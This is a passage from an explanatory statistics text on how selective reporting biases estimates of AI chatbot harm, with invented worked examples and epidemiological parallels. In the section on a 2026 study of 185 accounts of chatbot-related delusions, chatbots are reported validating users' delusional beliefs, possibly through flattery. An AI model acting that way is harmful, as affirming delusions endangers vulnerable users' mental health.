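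Hernán and Robins add the condition that it must make sense to imagine everyone being observed. People who drop out of a trial meet this condition because they could have stayed. An unreported conversation that ran to its end also meets it, because it was either harmful or harmless and a reviewer could have read it. If a safety system cut a conversation off halfway, however, whether it would have been harmful depends on messages that nobody wrote.

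### Weighting the reports from the invented month

In the invented month of 1,000,000 conversations, staff confirmed 440 harms among 2,428 user reports. An analyst with the traffic figures can compute a reporting rate for each setting of the new feature. Users reported 436 of the 200,000 conversations with the feature on, about one in 459, and 1,992 of the 800,000 with it off, about one in 402. Weighting the 40 confirmed harms with the feature on by 459 and the 400 with it off by 402 gives about 179,000 harms, a rate of 17.9%, when the true rate is 0.6%. The estimate matches the one calculated earlier because both assume that selection is ignorable given the feature.

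The weighting barely changes the estimate from the raw 18.1%, because the two reporting rates are almost equal. Adding topic, language or length to the model would help only as far as these variables explain why users report harmful conversations more often.

The analyst could not detect this problem from the effective sample size either. Because the weights are so similar, it is 2,421 out of 2,428. It measures how much precision is lost through weighting, not whether the weights are right.

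The correct weights depend on harm as well as on the feature. Dividing the reported harms by their true reporting probabilities, 10% with the feature off and 2% with it on, gives

400 / 0.10 + 40 / 0.02 = 6,000

This estimate equals the true rate of 0.6% and would be fairly precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.53% to 0.67%. But the effective sample size would fall to about 2,000, because the weights range from 10 or 50 for harmful reports to 500 for harmless ones. The correct weights would therefore look worse on this measure than the weights that were wrong by a factor of thirty.

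Normalizing also makes the estimate more variable in this case. The Horvitz-Thompson version uses only the 440 harmful reports and the known traffic, with a standard error of about 366 harms. The normalized version replaces the known traffic with a sum that counts each harmless report 500 times and so varies with how many arrive, and its standard error is about 388 harms.

The analyst can't calculate the 10% and the 2% from reports alone. The chance that a harmful conversation is reported with the feature off is the 400 reported harms divided by all 4,000 harms, but the 4,000 is part of what the analyst is trying to find out. The analyst could estimate the missing numbers by reading a random sample of the unreported conversations.

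### Two experiments with a known answer

Researchers can measure the error in a weighted estimate by hiding part of a complete dataset and using the rest to estimate the rate for the whole. Pan and Pan (2026) did something similar in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the language model GLM-5.3, then gave it each problem again with one intermediate value changed. It answered 50.7% of the changed problems correctly.

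Some published evaluations of model reasoning keep only the problems that a model solved in their original form. GLM-5.3 solved 515 original problems and answered the changed versions of those correctly 58.1% of the time, which overstated its accuracy on the changed versions of all the problems by 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan tried to remove this difference by weighting each selected problem by the inverse of its chance of being solved, which they estimated from the number of editable steps.

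Weighting by the number of steps removed only part of the gap. The estimate fell to 56.4% with a model in which the log-odds of success were linear in the number of steps, and to 55.5% with a separate probability for each number of steps. About two-thirds of the gap remained even with separate probabilities, because the number of steps explained only part of the link between solving a problem and coping with the change. Among problems with eight editable steps, for example, the rate was 50.0% for those the model had solved and 41.5% for all of them. The effective sample size was 472 out of 515.

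*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco, is closer to the problem of user reports. They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four AI responses each, scored by GPT-4 from 1 to 10. They called a response good if it scored at least 7, as 62.5% did. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the responses.

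In the simulation, selection depended on both topic and quality. For each topic, Morandi and Viswanathan drew a chance between 2% and 12% that a satisfied user would leave a rating. They multiplied it by a number between 1 and 10 to get the chance for a dissatisfied user. Every rated response got a thumbs-up if it was good and a thumbs-down if it was bad. About 16.7% of the responses received a rating, more than the 0.5% to 5% they cite for real products.

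Of the simulated ratings, 26.2% were positive. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its topic's overall rating rate raised the estimate to 37.9%, which was still 24.6 percentage points too low. Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the test with different limits on how much more likely dissatisfied users could be to respond than satisfied ones. The table below shows the errors in percentage points. Its last column is for a statistical model that also includes outside assumptions about how users respond.

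| Dissatisfied users respond up to | Raw ratings | Inverse-probability weighting | Model with assumptions about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time as often | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times as often | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times as often | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times as often | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

In the top row, only the topic affects who responds, so selection is ignorable given the topic and weighting is almost exact. The error grows as quality has more influence on who responds. In every row, the weights correct for users rating some topics more often than others, but not for unhappy users rating more often within a topic.

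### Two counts and three unknowns

For each topic, the analyst knows the total number of responses, how many received a thumbs-up and how many received a thumbs-down. The two rating counts are not enough to determine three unknowns: the share of good responses, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating and the chance that a dissatisfied user does. A better weighting formula would therefore not have recovered the share of good responses.

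A topic with 1,000 responses might receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. If all users rate 10% of the responses they receive, then 40% of the responses were good. But the same counts would arise if 80% were good and users rated 5% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, or if 20% were good and they rated 20% of good responses and 7.5% of bad ones.

Most of the models that Morandi and Viswanathan tested handled this badly. Their basic model assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users in a topic respond equally often. It gave 36.4%, close to the weighted estimate, for the same reason. A model with one pair of response rates for all topics gave 84.7%, which was too high. Another model, with separate rates for each topic but almost no assumptions about their size, gave 30.0%, with an interval from 14.0% to 52.7% that still did not include the true value.

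Adding a prior, a statement of how plausible different values are before looking at the data, improved the estimate. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users probably respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are probably about 2.5 times as likely to respond. They assumed nothing definite about quality. With these priors the estimate rose to 54.8%, and the 95% interval, from 37.6% to 72.0%, contained the true 62.5%.

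In the invented topic, the first assumption would influence the estimate most. If satisfied users respond 7% of the time, 40 thumbs-up imply about 570 good responses out of 1,000. The remaining 430 produced 60 thumbs-down, a response rate of 14%, or twice the rate for satisfied users. That is also plausible under the second assumption, so the model would assign a higher probability to a bad-response rate near 43% than to one near 20% or 80%.

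### How much the priors supplied

This method depends on the priors being about right, as they were in the experiment. The simulation drew response rates for satisfied users from a range of 2% to 12%, and the prior was centered on the midpoint, 7%. The multiplier for dissatisfied users had a median of about 3.2, not far from the assumed 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan state that they calibrated the default response rate on the simulator.

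A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed rate at which satisfied users give a thumbs-up. In the simulation, about 4.4% of all responses received one. A rate of 7% implies that about 62% of responses were good, which is almost exactly the true share. A rate of 10% would imply 44%, and a rate of 5% would imply 87%. The full model is less sensitive to the assumed rate because its priors are broad and it also uses the thumbs-down, but the counts alone are not enough to determine which rate is correct.

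For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from dashboard counts. Suppose 5% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. They assume that half of all interactions are good, which implies that 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users respond. Dividing the 5% thumbs-up rate by the 10% response rate then gives 50% good, which is the starting assumption. They argue that the procedure isn't circular because the priors are wide enough to cover a range of true qualities. The wide priors do make the interval reflect the uncertainty, but the middle of the interval still depends heavily on the assumed 50%.

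They also repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates, and the 95% interval contained the true value every time. This is good evidence that the model works when users behave roughly as it assumes. It is weaker evidence about real users, because all 50 runs drew response rates from the same ranges. The intervals were typically about 40 points wide, compared with less than 6 points for the basic model, whose intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs.

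When dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the priors built in a difference that didn't exist, and the model's estimate was off by 12.5 points, compared with 0.2 for plain weighting. An analyst would have to know which situation applied before choosing a method, and can't tell from the ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan checked how well each model predicted the feedback counts of topics left out of the fitting. The basic model and the one with informed priors did about equally well, although the basic model's estimate of true quality had been off by 26 points and the other's by 8.

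Morandi and Viswanathan also left out much of the data. To form topics, they used an algorithm that groups similar prompts and labels those with few close neighbors as noise. They discarded the noise, 9,768 of the 20,000 responses, because a tiny or incoherent topic gives an unreliable estimate. In a live service, this would give nearly half the traffic no chance of contributing to the estimate, and unusual conversations may well be harmful more or less often than common ones.

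The experiment measured quality, which was good more often than not, whereas harm is usually rare. In the invented month, nearly all of the 200,000 conversations with the feature on were harmless. An analyst who is confident that harm is rare can therefore use the 396 harmless reports to estimate the reporting rate for harmless conversations at about 0.2%. The harm rate and the chance that a harmful conversation is reported remain unknown, and the 40 confirmed harms determine only their product. A prior that put the chance of a report between 1% and 5% would therefore allow a harm rate anywhere from 2% down to 0.4%.

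## When looking only at reported cases reverses an association

In the invented month, conversations with the new feature on were twice as likely to be harmful, but among the reports, confirmed harm was less common with it on. Staff confirmed harm in 40 of the 436 reports with the feature on (9%) and in 400 of the 1,992 with it off (20%). An analyst who had only these reports would conclude that the feature roughly halves the risk. Every label is correct, and the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

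The odds ratio is the easiest measure for tracing what went wrong. The odds of harm are the number of harmful conversations divided by the number of harmless ones. Across all traffic, the odds ratio is

(2,000 / 198,000) ÷ (4,000 / 796,000) = 2.01

and among the reports it is

(40 / 396) ÷ (400 / 1,592) = 0.40

### The factor that reporting introduces

With the feature on, users reported 2% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones. Harmful conversations were therefore 10 times as likely to enter the file, which makes the odds of harm in the file 10 times the odds in the traffic. With the feature off, users reported 10% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones, so the odds in the file are 50 times the odds in the traffic. Multiplying the traffic odds ratio of 2.01 by 10/50 gives an odds ratio of 0.40 in the file.

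The general rule follows from Bayes' rule. For conversations with exposure x,

P(Y=1 | X=x, R=1) / P(Y=0 | X=x, R=1) = [P(Y=1 | X=x) / P(Y=0 | X=x)] × [P(R=1 | X=x, Y=1) / P(R=1 | X=x, Y=0)]

The overall chance of a report, P(R=1 | X=x), would appear in both halves of the fraction on the left, so it cancels. Dividing the equation for X=1 by the equation for X=0 gives

odds ratio among reports = true odds ratio × factor

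where the factor is

[P(R=1 | X=1, Y=1) / P(R=1 | X=1, Y=0)] ÷ [P(R=1 | X=0, Y=1) / P(R=1 | X=0, Y=0)]

Jiang and Ding (2016) give a short proof in *The Directions of Selection Bias* and describe the result as well known. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, express the same factor through a model of the logarithm of the reporting probability:

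log P(R=1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

Here δ₁ is the effect of the feature on reports of harmless conversations, δ₂ is the effect of harm on reporting when the feature is off, and the interaction δ₃ is the change in the effect of harm when the feature is on. Substituting the model into the factor cancels everything except δ₃, so the factor is exp(δ₃). When X and Y each take two values, the four parameters can reproduce any four reporting probabilities, so the model doesn't restrict how people report. In the invented month, δ₁ is 0, δ₂ is log 50 (3.91), and δ₃ is log 0.2 (−1.61).

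The factor depends only on the four reporting probabilities. If harm became ten times rarer and users kept their reporting habits, the factor would still be 0.2.

### When the direction changes

The odds ratio among reports is correct if the factor is 1. Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, gives two conditions, either of which guarantees this: selection is ignorable given the exposure, or it depends only on harm. (Either may hold only within groups that share the same covariates, in which case the odds ratio is correct within those groups.)

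The factor can also be 1 when both the exposure and harm affect reporting, as long as their effects multiply. Suppose the feature halved the chance of a report, from 10% to 5% for harmful conversations and from 0.2% to 0.1% for harmless ones. The file would contain 100 harmful and 198 harmless reports with the feature on, and the odds ratio would be 2.01. Being reported is still a collider, but restricting the analysis to reports does not bias the odds ratio.

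If the true odds ratio is above 1, the association reverses when the factor falls below one divided by that odds ratio. Here the threshold is 1/2.01, just under 0.5. The table varies how often users report harm with the feature on and holds the other three reporting probabilities fixed.

| Chance that users report harm with the feature on | Factor | Odds ratio among reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4.02 |
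| 10% | 1 | 2.01 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.40 |

A weak association is easier to reverse than a strong one. If the feature had multiplied the odds of harm by 10 instead of 2, the same reporting habits would have given an odds ratio of 2 among the reports, which is far too low but still above 1. Selective reporting can also make a protective feature look dangerous if it inflates the odds ratio enough.

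An analyst who can't estimate the four probabilities may still be able to work out the direction of the bias. According to Jiang and Ding, the odds ratio among reports is at or below the true value if the exposure and harm push reporting in the same direction and their joint effect is no larger than their separate effects combined. This holds whether the separate effects are added, multiplied, or combined on the odds scale.

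Complaints could easily meet these conditions. Suppose 0.2% of users complain about a harmless conversation with the feature off. Harm adds 10 percentage points to that chance, and annoyance with the new feature adds 1 point, whether or not there was harm. Turning the feature on then raises the chance of a complaint from 0.2% to 1.2% for harmless conversations and from 10.2% to 11.2% for harmful ones, so the factor is (11.2 / 1.2) ÷ (10.2 / 0.2) = 0.18. The association reverses even though the feature makes users more likely to report harm, because annoyance multiplies the chance of a complaint by six for harmless conversations and by only about 1.1 for harmful ones.

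Jiang and Ding apply their rule to a study of sudden infant death. Among families in the study, the odds ratio between sudden infant death and mothers' reported antibiotic use in pregnancy was 1.42. If antibiotic use and the death each made a family more likely to be in the study, and having both had no extra effect, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42.

The bias can also be upward. Joseph Berkson gave the classic example in 1946, using diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2018) discuss it in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* and point out that two diseases unrelated in the population can be positively or negatively associated among hospital patients, depending on how patients come to be admitted. With Berkson's admission probabilities, the factor is above 1.

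Gkatzionis and colleagues checked the formula on real data from a long-running study of families around Bristol. A baby's sex is settled at conception, so the mother's education and smoking should not predict it, and in the full study neither clearly did. By the time the children were 20, 35.9% of the daughters and 22.0% of the sons returned a questionnaire. Among those who did, the mother's education was clearly associated with the child's sex. Its coefficient, the change in the log-odds, was 0.134 higher than in the full study, close to the estimated interaction of 0.133 between education and sex in returning the questionnaire.

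The coefficient for smoking changed sign, from 0.054 in the full study to −0.149 among the respondents, although the first figure was compatible with zero. Age and depression affected who responded about as clearly as smoking did, but they hardly interacted with the child's sex, and their coefficients barely changed. Showing that a trait affects participation is therefore not enough to show that it causes bias.

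This matters for inverse-probability weighting because analysts often build the weights from a model without interactions. Gkatzionis and colleagues warn in the journal version (2025) that using a log-additive weighting model with no interactions amounts to assuming no collider bias, and using a logistic one amounts to assuming little. In the invented month, weights based on the feature alone multiply every feature-on report by one number and every other report by another. Both multipliers cancel out of the odds ratio, which stays at exactly 0.40. Adding the missing interaction would require knowing which unreported conversations were harmful.

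### Risk ratios and rates per conversation

Many analysts prefer the risk ratio, the share of harm with the exposure divided by the share without it. Among the reports it is 9.2% / 20.1%, or 0.46, when the true value is 2. Gkatzionis and colleagues show in their supplement that it equals

true risk ratio × [P(R=1 | X=1, Y=1) / P(R=1 | X=0, Y=1)] × [P(R=1 | X=0) / P(R=1 | X=1)]

The last bracket contains the overall reporting rates, which depend on how common harm is and how strongly it affects reporting, so the risk ratio can be wrong even if δ₃ is 0. For example, if users in both groups report 10% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones, the odds ratio is correct but the risk ratio is 1.67 (33.6% / 20.1%) instead of 2. The bias disappears if δ₂ is also 0, meaning that harm doesn't affect reporting, or if the exposure and harm are unrelated to begin with.

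This affects the size of the risk ratio but not its direction. An odds ratio and a risk ratio calculated from the same table of counts are on the same side of 1, so the risk ratio among reports reverses exactly when the odds ratio does.

An analyst who has the traffic figures might hope to avoid the problem by dividing confirmed harms by all conversations in each group. That gives 40 / 200,000, or 0.02%, with the feature on and 400 / 800,000, or 0.05%, with it off. The rate ratio is 0.4, so the feature still looks safer. The harmless reports no longer matter, but each rate is now the true harm rate multiplied by the chance that users report harm:

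rate ratio = true risk ratio × [P(R=1 | X=1, Y=1) / P(R=1 | X=0, Y=1)] = 2 × (2% / 10%) = 0.4

The two methods agree here only because users report harmless conversations equally often in both groups. They differ if the feature mainly causes irrelevant complaints. Suppose users report 10% of harmful conversations in both groups, but 1% of harmless ones with the feature on and 0.2% with it off. The odds ratio among reports is again 0.40, but the rate ratio is now 0.1% / 0.05%, which gives the correct value of 2.

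Together, the traffic figures and the harmless reports give one of the two reporting rates in the factor, the 0.2% chance in each group that users report a harmless conversation. The chance that they report a harmful one (2% in one group and 10% in the other) remains unknown.

### The low-birth-weight paradox

Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to be born small and to die in infancy. But among low-birth-weight babies in the United States in 1991, those of smokers had a lower death rate than those of nonsmokers, with a relative rate of 0.79. According to *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death*, such results raised doubts about whether smoking harmed these babies.

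The likely explanation is that the small babies of nonsmokers are small for worse reasons. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's account of it. If a small baby's mother smokes, smoking is probably why the baby is small. If she doesn't, something else must be the reason, possibly malnutrition or a birth defect, and those are much more dangerous. The diagram is

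smoking → low birth weight ← birth defect → death

with a further arrow from smoking to death.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse an effect. Suppose smokers and nonsmokers each have 10,000 births, and 200 babies in each group have serious birth defects. All of the babies with defects are small.

| Low-birth-weight babies | Mother smokes | Mother doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| With a birth defect | 200, of whom 50 die (25%) | 200, of whom 40 die (20%) |
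| Without one | 1,000, of whom 30 die (3%) | 300, of whom 6 die (2%) |
| All | 1,200, of whom 80 die (6.7%) | 500, of whom 46 die (9.2%) |

Smoking raises the death rate in both rows, but the overall rate is lower for smokers' babies because smoking has added hundreds of fairly robust babies to the group. Comparing babies with the same defect status would remove the reversal, but researchers could do this only if they had recorded the defects.

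Harm leads users to complain, but a baby's death doesn't cause its low birth weight. The formula covers both cases because, as Gkatzionis and colleagues stress, it depends only on how the chance of selection varies with exposure and outcome, whatever the causal structure behind that variation.

### The obesity paradox

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes and heart disease, but obese patients with these diseases often seem to live longer than thinner ones. *Body mass index versus surrogate measures of central adiposity as independent predictors* cites a meta-analysis of 414,587 people with type 2 diabetes. Mortality was lowest in the overweight range of body mass index for women and in the obese range for men.

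Collider bias could explain this in the same way as for birth weight. Diabetes in a thin person may have a more dangerous cause than diabetes in an obese person, so a study restricted to diabetics would compare obese patients with unusually ill thin patients. Researchers accept that this mechanism exists but disagree about whether it is strong enough to explain the finding.

Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016) argued in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* that collider bias probably doesn't fully explain why obesity is associated with lower mortality among diabetics. They modeled obesity, diabetes, death and one unmeasured factor that causes both diabetes and death. When they set the true effect of obesity on death to an odds ratio of 2.7 (a log-odds of 1), the association among diabetics reversed only if the other effects were much larger. In their example,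 the effects of obesity on diabetes and of the unmeasured factor on both diabetes and death each had an odds ratio of about 20 (a log-odds of 3), and the reversed association was still small. They think doctors would be unlikely to overlook a factor with effects that large.

They also note that studies have found a protective effect of obesity in the general population, which isn't selected by disease. The central-adiposity study likewise cites a meta-analysis of 97 general-population studies in which overweight people had a survival advantage. Restricting a study to diabetics can't produce an advantage in studies without that restriction. But this evidence concerns overweight more than obesity, so it weakens the collider explanation without ruling it out.

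Viallon and Dufournet (2016) replied in *Can collider bias fully explain the obesity paradox?* that Sperrin and colleagues had derived the causal effect incorrectly. Some obese diabetics would never have developed diabetes if they had been thin, and would have lived longer. Once this benefit is counted, the true effect of obesity among diabetics is more harmful than Sperrin and colleagues calculated, and further from the observed association. Viallon and Dufournet accept that the original argument is mostly valid for a narrower quantity, the direct effect of obesity when everyone has diabetes.

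Viallon and Dufournet then found settings in which even the direct effect was harmful while the association among diabetics looked protective. They let the effects on death interact and gave several of them a log-odds of 2 or 3. With the other parameters at their default values, their formulas give an odds ratio of about 0.66 among diabetics and a direct effect of about 1.1. But because the interactions add up, the unmeasured factor in this setting multiplies the odds of death among thin diabetics by about 150. It is even harder to imagine anyone overlooking an effect that large than the 20 in the earlier model. They have shown that collider bias could account for the whole paradox, but not that it is likely to.

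In a later review, *Collider stratification bias II*, Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) conclude that the bias is small in many cases but reverses the effect in others. They work through a bound that Smith and VanderWeele derived in *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018). If all four risk ratios in the bound are 4, the observed risk ratio can be up to 5.2 times too large.

Banack and colleagues also explain that the bias tends to be larger when exposure and outcome both affect selection directly than when they act through other causes. The obesity debate concerns the weaker, indirect kind, because death doesn't cause diabetes. In user reports, however, harm directly affects selection by leading people to complain, and in the invented month it makes a report up to 50 times as likely. So doubts that this bias explains the obesity paradox shouldn't much reassure someone analyzing user reports.

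### Thumbs-down records, flags and escalated cases

Analysts can use the formula to reason about an AI dataset before anyone has measured its reporting probabilities. They need to ask how the exposure changes the reporting of harmful conversations and, separately, of harmless ones.

For **thumbs-down records**, suppose the exposure is a new model version. A more agreeable version would push the factor below 1 if users noticed less of the harm, and so would a version whose irritating style drew more complaints about harmless conversations. A version that made fewer ordinary mistakes would push the factor above 1. If it halved the chance of a complaint about a harmless conversation and changed nothing else, the factor would be 2, and two equally safe versions would appear to differ by an odds ratio of 2 because harm would make up a larger share of the complaints about the new one. Warnings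 that teach users to recognize harm would also push the factor above 1, making the version with the warnings look more dangerous.

For **classifier flags**, the factor compares how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless text in each group. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones when a companion mode is off, a ratio of 900. When the mode is on, emotional language is common, and the classifier flags 95% and 0.5%, a ratio of 190. The factor is 190 / 900, or 0.21. A true odds ratio of 2 would appear as 0.42 among flagged conversations, even though the classifier catches a slightly larger share of harmful conversations when the mode is on.

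A good classifier is especially prone to this because it already flags most harmful conversations. The exposure can barely raise that share, but it can multiply the false alarms many times over. The factor would be above 1 if the classifier had learned mainly from companion-mode transcripts and recognized harm better there. For example, if it flagged 80% of harmful conversations with the mode on and 40% with it off, with the same false-alarm rate in both, the factor would be 2. Developers can measure these percentages by labeling conversations on both sides of the threshold.

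For **escalated cases**, the factor for the reports or flags they came from is multiplied by a second factor for the reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers in the invented month escalate 90% of harmful reports in both groups. They escalate 5% of harmless reports with the feature off but 20% with it on, because managers want to see anything unusual about a new launch. The second factor is (90 / 20) ÷ (90 / 5) = 0.25. Multiplying it by the original 0.2 gives 0.05, and the odds ratio among escalated cases is 0.10. The second factor would be above 1 if reviewers looked harder for harm involving the feature but treated harmless reports the same in both groups.

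Such an instruction can also recreate the birth-weight paradox among cases that are all harmful. If reviewers escalate every companion-mode case but only the most serious of the others, the companion-mode cases will look milder than the rest. An analyst who asked which escalated users later needed medical help might then find that companion mode appears to protect them.

If reviewers escalate only harmful conversations, the file contains no harmless ones, and the odds ratio between the exposure and harm can't be calculated. The analyst can still compare harms per conversation between the two groups, but the resulting ratio is biased by a factor equal to the ratio of their escalation probabilities. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* recommends considering collider bias in every study that includes only cases.

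### The 185 reports of chatbot-related harm

A dataset of this kind already exists for mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes accounts that a support group, The Human Line Project, collected through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and unusable entries left 95 accounts from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

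Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 accounts. They judged that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 59 accounts, including 50 of the 102 with clear delusions. Validation therefore appears in 49% of the accounts with clear delusions and 11% of the other 83, an odds ratio of about 7.9.

This association holds among people who filled in the form, and its size among chatbot users in general is unknown. If delusions and validation were separate reasons to contact the group, the factor would probably be below 1 and the true odds ratio higher than the observed one. But news coverage has described people whose chatbots fed their delusions, and someone who had experienced both might be much more likely to recognize the story and contact the group, which would put the factor above 1. A factor of 7.9 would produce the whole association even if the true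 odds ratio were 1. Part of the association may also come from the coding, since a clinician would find little to mark as validated in an account that describes no unusual belief.

The accounts depend heavily on who wrote them:

| | First-hand accounts (95) | Second-hand accounts (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
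| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |

Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who have lost insight may be less able to recognize or report a delusion, and that relatives may report more severe or conspicuous cases. The form for relatives also includes a direct question about whether the person withdrew from other people, which may have raised the count of isolation. The combined figure for isolation, 56.8%, depends on the almost equal numbers of first-hand and second-hand accounts. With 9 second-hand accounts instead of 90, it would have been about 35%.

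Mixing first-hand and second-hand accounts can also create associations. Even if isolation and loss of insight were unrelated within each type of account, they would have an odds ratio of about 2.4 in the combined file, because both are much more common in second-hand accounts. An analyst should therefore compare these features within each type before drawing conclusions about how they are linked.

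The same caution applies to the kinds of delusion. Among the 102 accounts with clear delusions, grandiose beliefs were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, which Morrin and colleagues suggest might reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. But across all the second-hand accounts, 41 described grandiose beliefs and 23 described persecutory ones, compared with 19 and 17 of the first-hand accounts. Most of the excess therefore comes from other people's reports. Relatives may notice grandiose beliefs more readily, or people who hold them may see no reason to complain.

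ChatGPT appears in 68.1% of the accounts, which the researchers say may reflect its market share. Comparing its risk with another chatbot's would require knowing how many people use each and how readily they contact the group. The file can't show whether chatbot use is associated with delusions, because everyone described in it used a chatbot.

Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning signal, not as evidence of prevalence or causation. The accounts are unverified, but they describe hospital admissions, lost jobs and four deaths by suicide, which is a good reason to investigate. All four deaths come from second-hand accounts. People who died or never regained insight could be counted only if someone close to them wrote in.

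## Following users who cut back, leave or are removed

Some harms build up over weeks or months, such as dependence on a chatbot or withdrawal from other people. To find out whether heavy use causes them, an analyst has to follow the same users over time. The unit of analysis is then a person instead of a conversation, and the exposure is a history of use, such as heavy use in March and light use in April. Users choose much of that history themselves, and their choices depend on how they are doing. If people who feel worse cut back or close their accounts, those who are still heavy users after six months will be the ones who coped well, and heavy use will look safer than it is.

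Epidemiologists who study workplaces call this problem the healthy-worker survivor effect. Workers who become ill tend to reduce their hours or leave, so the people with the longest exposure to a hazard are unusually healthy. *Component Associations of the Healthy Worker Survivor Bias in Medical Radiation Workers* breaks the effect into three links: past exposure affects whether someone stays in work, being in work affects later exposure, and work status is associated with the illness being studied. Employers' tendency to hire healthy people is a separate bias.

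AI usage data have a similar problem. In a report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, and about 3 points more likely when the comparison was limited to the same kinds of task. They may have learned to use Claude better, but the company points out that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped. Suppose half of new users succeed in 50% of their conversations and half succeed in 80%, an average of 65%. If 40% of the less successful users and 60% of the more successful ones are still using it six months later, the remaining users average 68%, even though nobody has improved.

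### Two months of heavy and light use

Adjusting for the reason people cut back isn't enough, as an invented example shows. A chatbot has 2,000 new users, of whom 1,000 use it heavily in the first month and 1,000 lightly. Half of each group are fragile, a trait that nobody records. By the end of the study, 50% of fragile users and 10% of robust ones have come to harm, however much they used the chatbot. Heavy use therefore has no effect, and the harm rate is 30% among both heavy and light users.

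Heavy use does cause distress, though. After the first month, 20% of robust light users and 60% of robust heavy users are distressed. Among fragile users, the figures are 60% for light users and 80% for heavy users. Distress then makes heavy use less likely. In the second month, 20% of distressed users use the chatbot heavily, compared with 80% of the others.

| Month 1 | Month 2 | Users | Users who come to harm | Harm rate |
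|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Heavy | 380 | 102 | 26.8% |
| Heavy | Light | 620 | 198 | 31.9% |
| Light | Heavy | 560 | 144 | 25.7% |
| Light | Light | 440 | 156 | 35.5% |

Distressed users are more often fragile, and most of them use the chatbot lightly in the second month. As a result, always-heavy users have a lower harm rate than never-heavy users, which makes heavy use appear to protect people.

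The obvious remedy is to compare users who were equally distressed after the first month:

| Month 1 | After month 1 | Robust users | Fragile users | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Distressed | 300 | 400 | 32.9% |
| Light | Distressed | 100 | 300 | 40.0% |
| Heavy | Not distressed | 200 | 100 | 23.3% |
| Light | Not distressed | 400 | 200 | 23.3% |

This works for the second month. Among distressed users who began with heavy use, for example, the harm rate is 32.9% whether they continued it or cut back. But it creates a new error for the first month, when heavy use now looks protective among distressed users, with a harm rate of 32.9% compared with 40% for the rest.

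The diagram shows why:

month-1 use → distress ← fragility → harm, with a further arrow distress → month-2 use

Distress is a collider, like low birth weight in the comparison of smokers' and nonsmokers' babies. Of the distressed light users, 75% are fragile, compared with 57% of the distressed heavy users. (The undistressed show no such gap only because, with these numbers, the effects of heavy use and fragility on staying free of distress multiply exactly.)

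In an ordinary regression of harm on use in both months, month-2 use looks protective if distress is left out, and month-1 use looks protective if it is included. Adjusting for distress would cause a further error if distress itself led to harm. Heavy use would then cause some harm by making people distressed, and comparing equally distressed users would hide that harm.

### Weighting a whole history

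Weighting avoids the choice. The analyst counts each user as one divided by the probability of their month-2 use, given whether they were distressed. Of the 380 always-heavy users, 140 were distressed and had only a 20% chance of heavy use in the second month, so each counts as 5. The other 240 had an 80% chance, so each counts as 1.25. Harm came to 46 of the distressed users and 56 of the others, which gives

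(46 × 5 + 56 × 1.25) / (140 × 5 + 240 × 1.25) = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

The same calculation gives 30% for the other three histories. In the weighted data, distress no longer predicts heavy chatbot use in the second month, even though the analyst has not split users by distress. The analyst also doesn't need to measure fragility, because it affects second-month use only through distress. If fragile users had also cut back for unrecorded reasons, the weights would have left some bias.

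The weighted rates estimate a marginal structural model, which is a model of the outcome under each possible exposure history. For two months it can be written as

logit P(Y^(x₁,x₂) = 1) = α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where the logit is the log-odds and Y^(x₁,x₂) is whether a user would come to harm with use x₁ in the first month and x₂ in the second, each being 1 for heavy and 0 for light. "Structural" means that the coefficients describe causal effects, and "marginal" means that they apply to the whole population and not to people with a particular level of distress. In the example α₁ and α₂ are both 0.

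Analysts usually prefer stabilized weights, which put a second probability on top of the fraction. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) gives a two-period formula that, with X for exposure and Z for covariates, reads

SW = [P(X₁) / P(X₁ | Z₁)] × [P(X₂ | X₁) / P(X₂ | X₁, Z₁, Z₂)]

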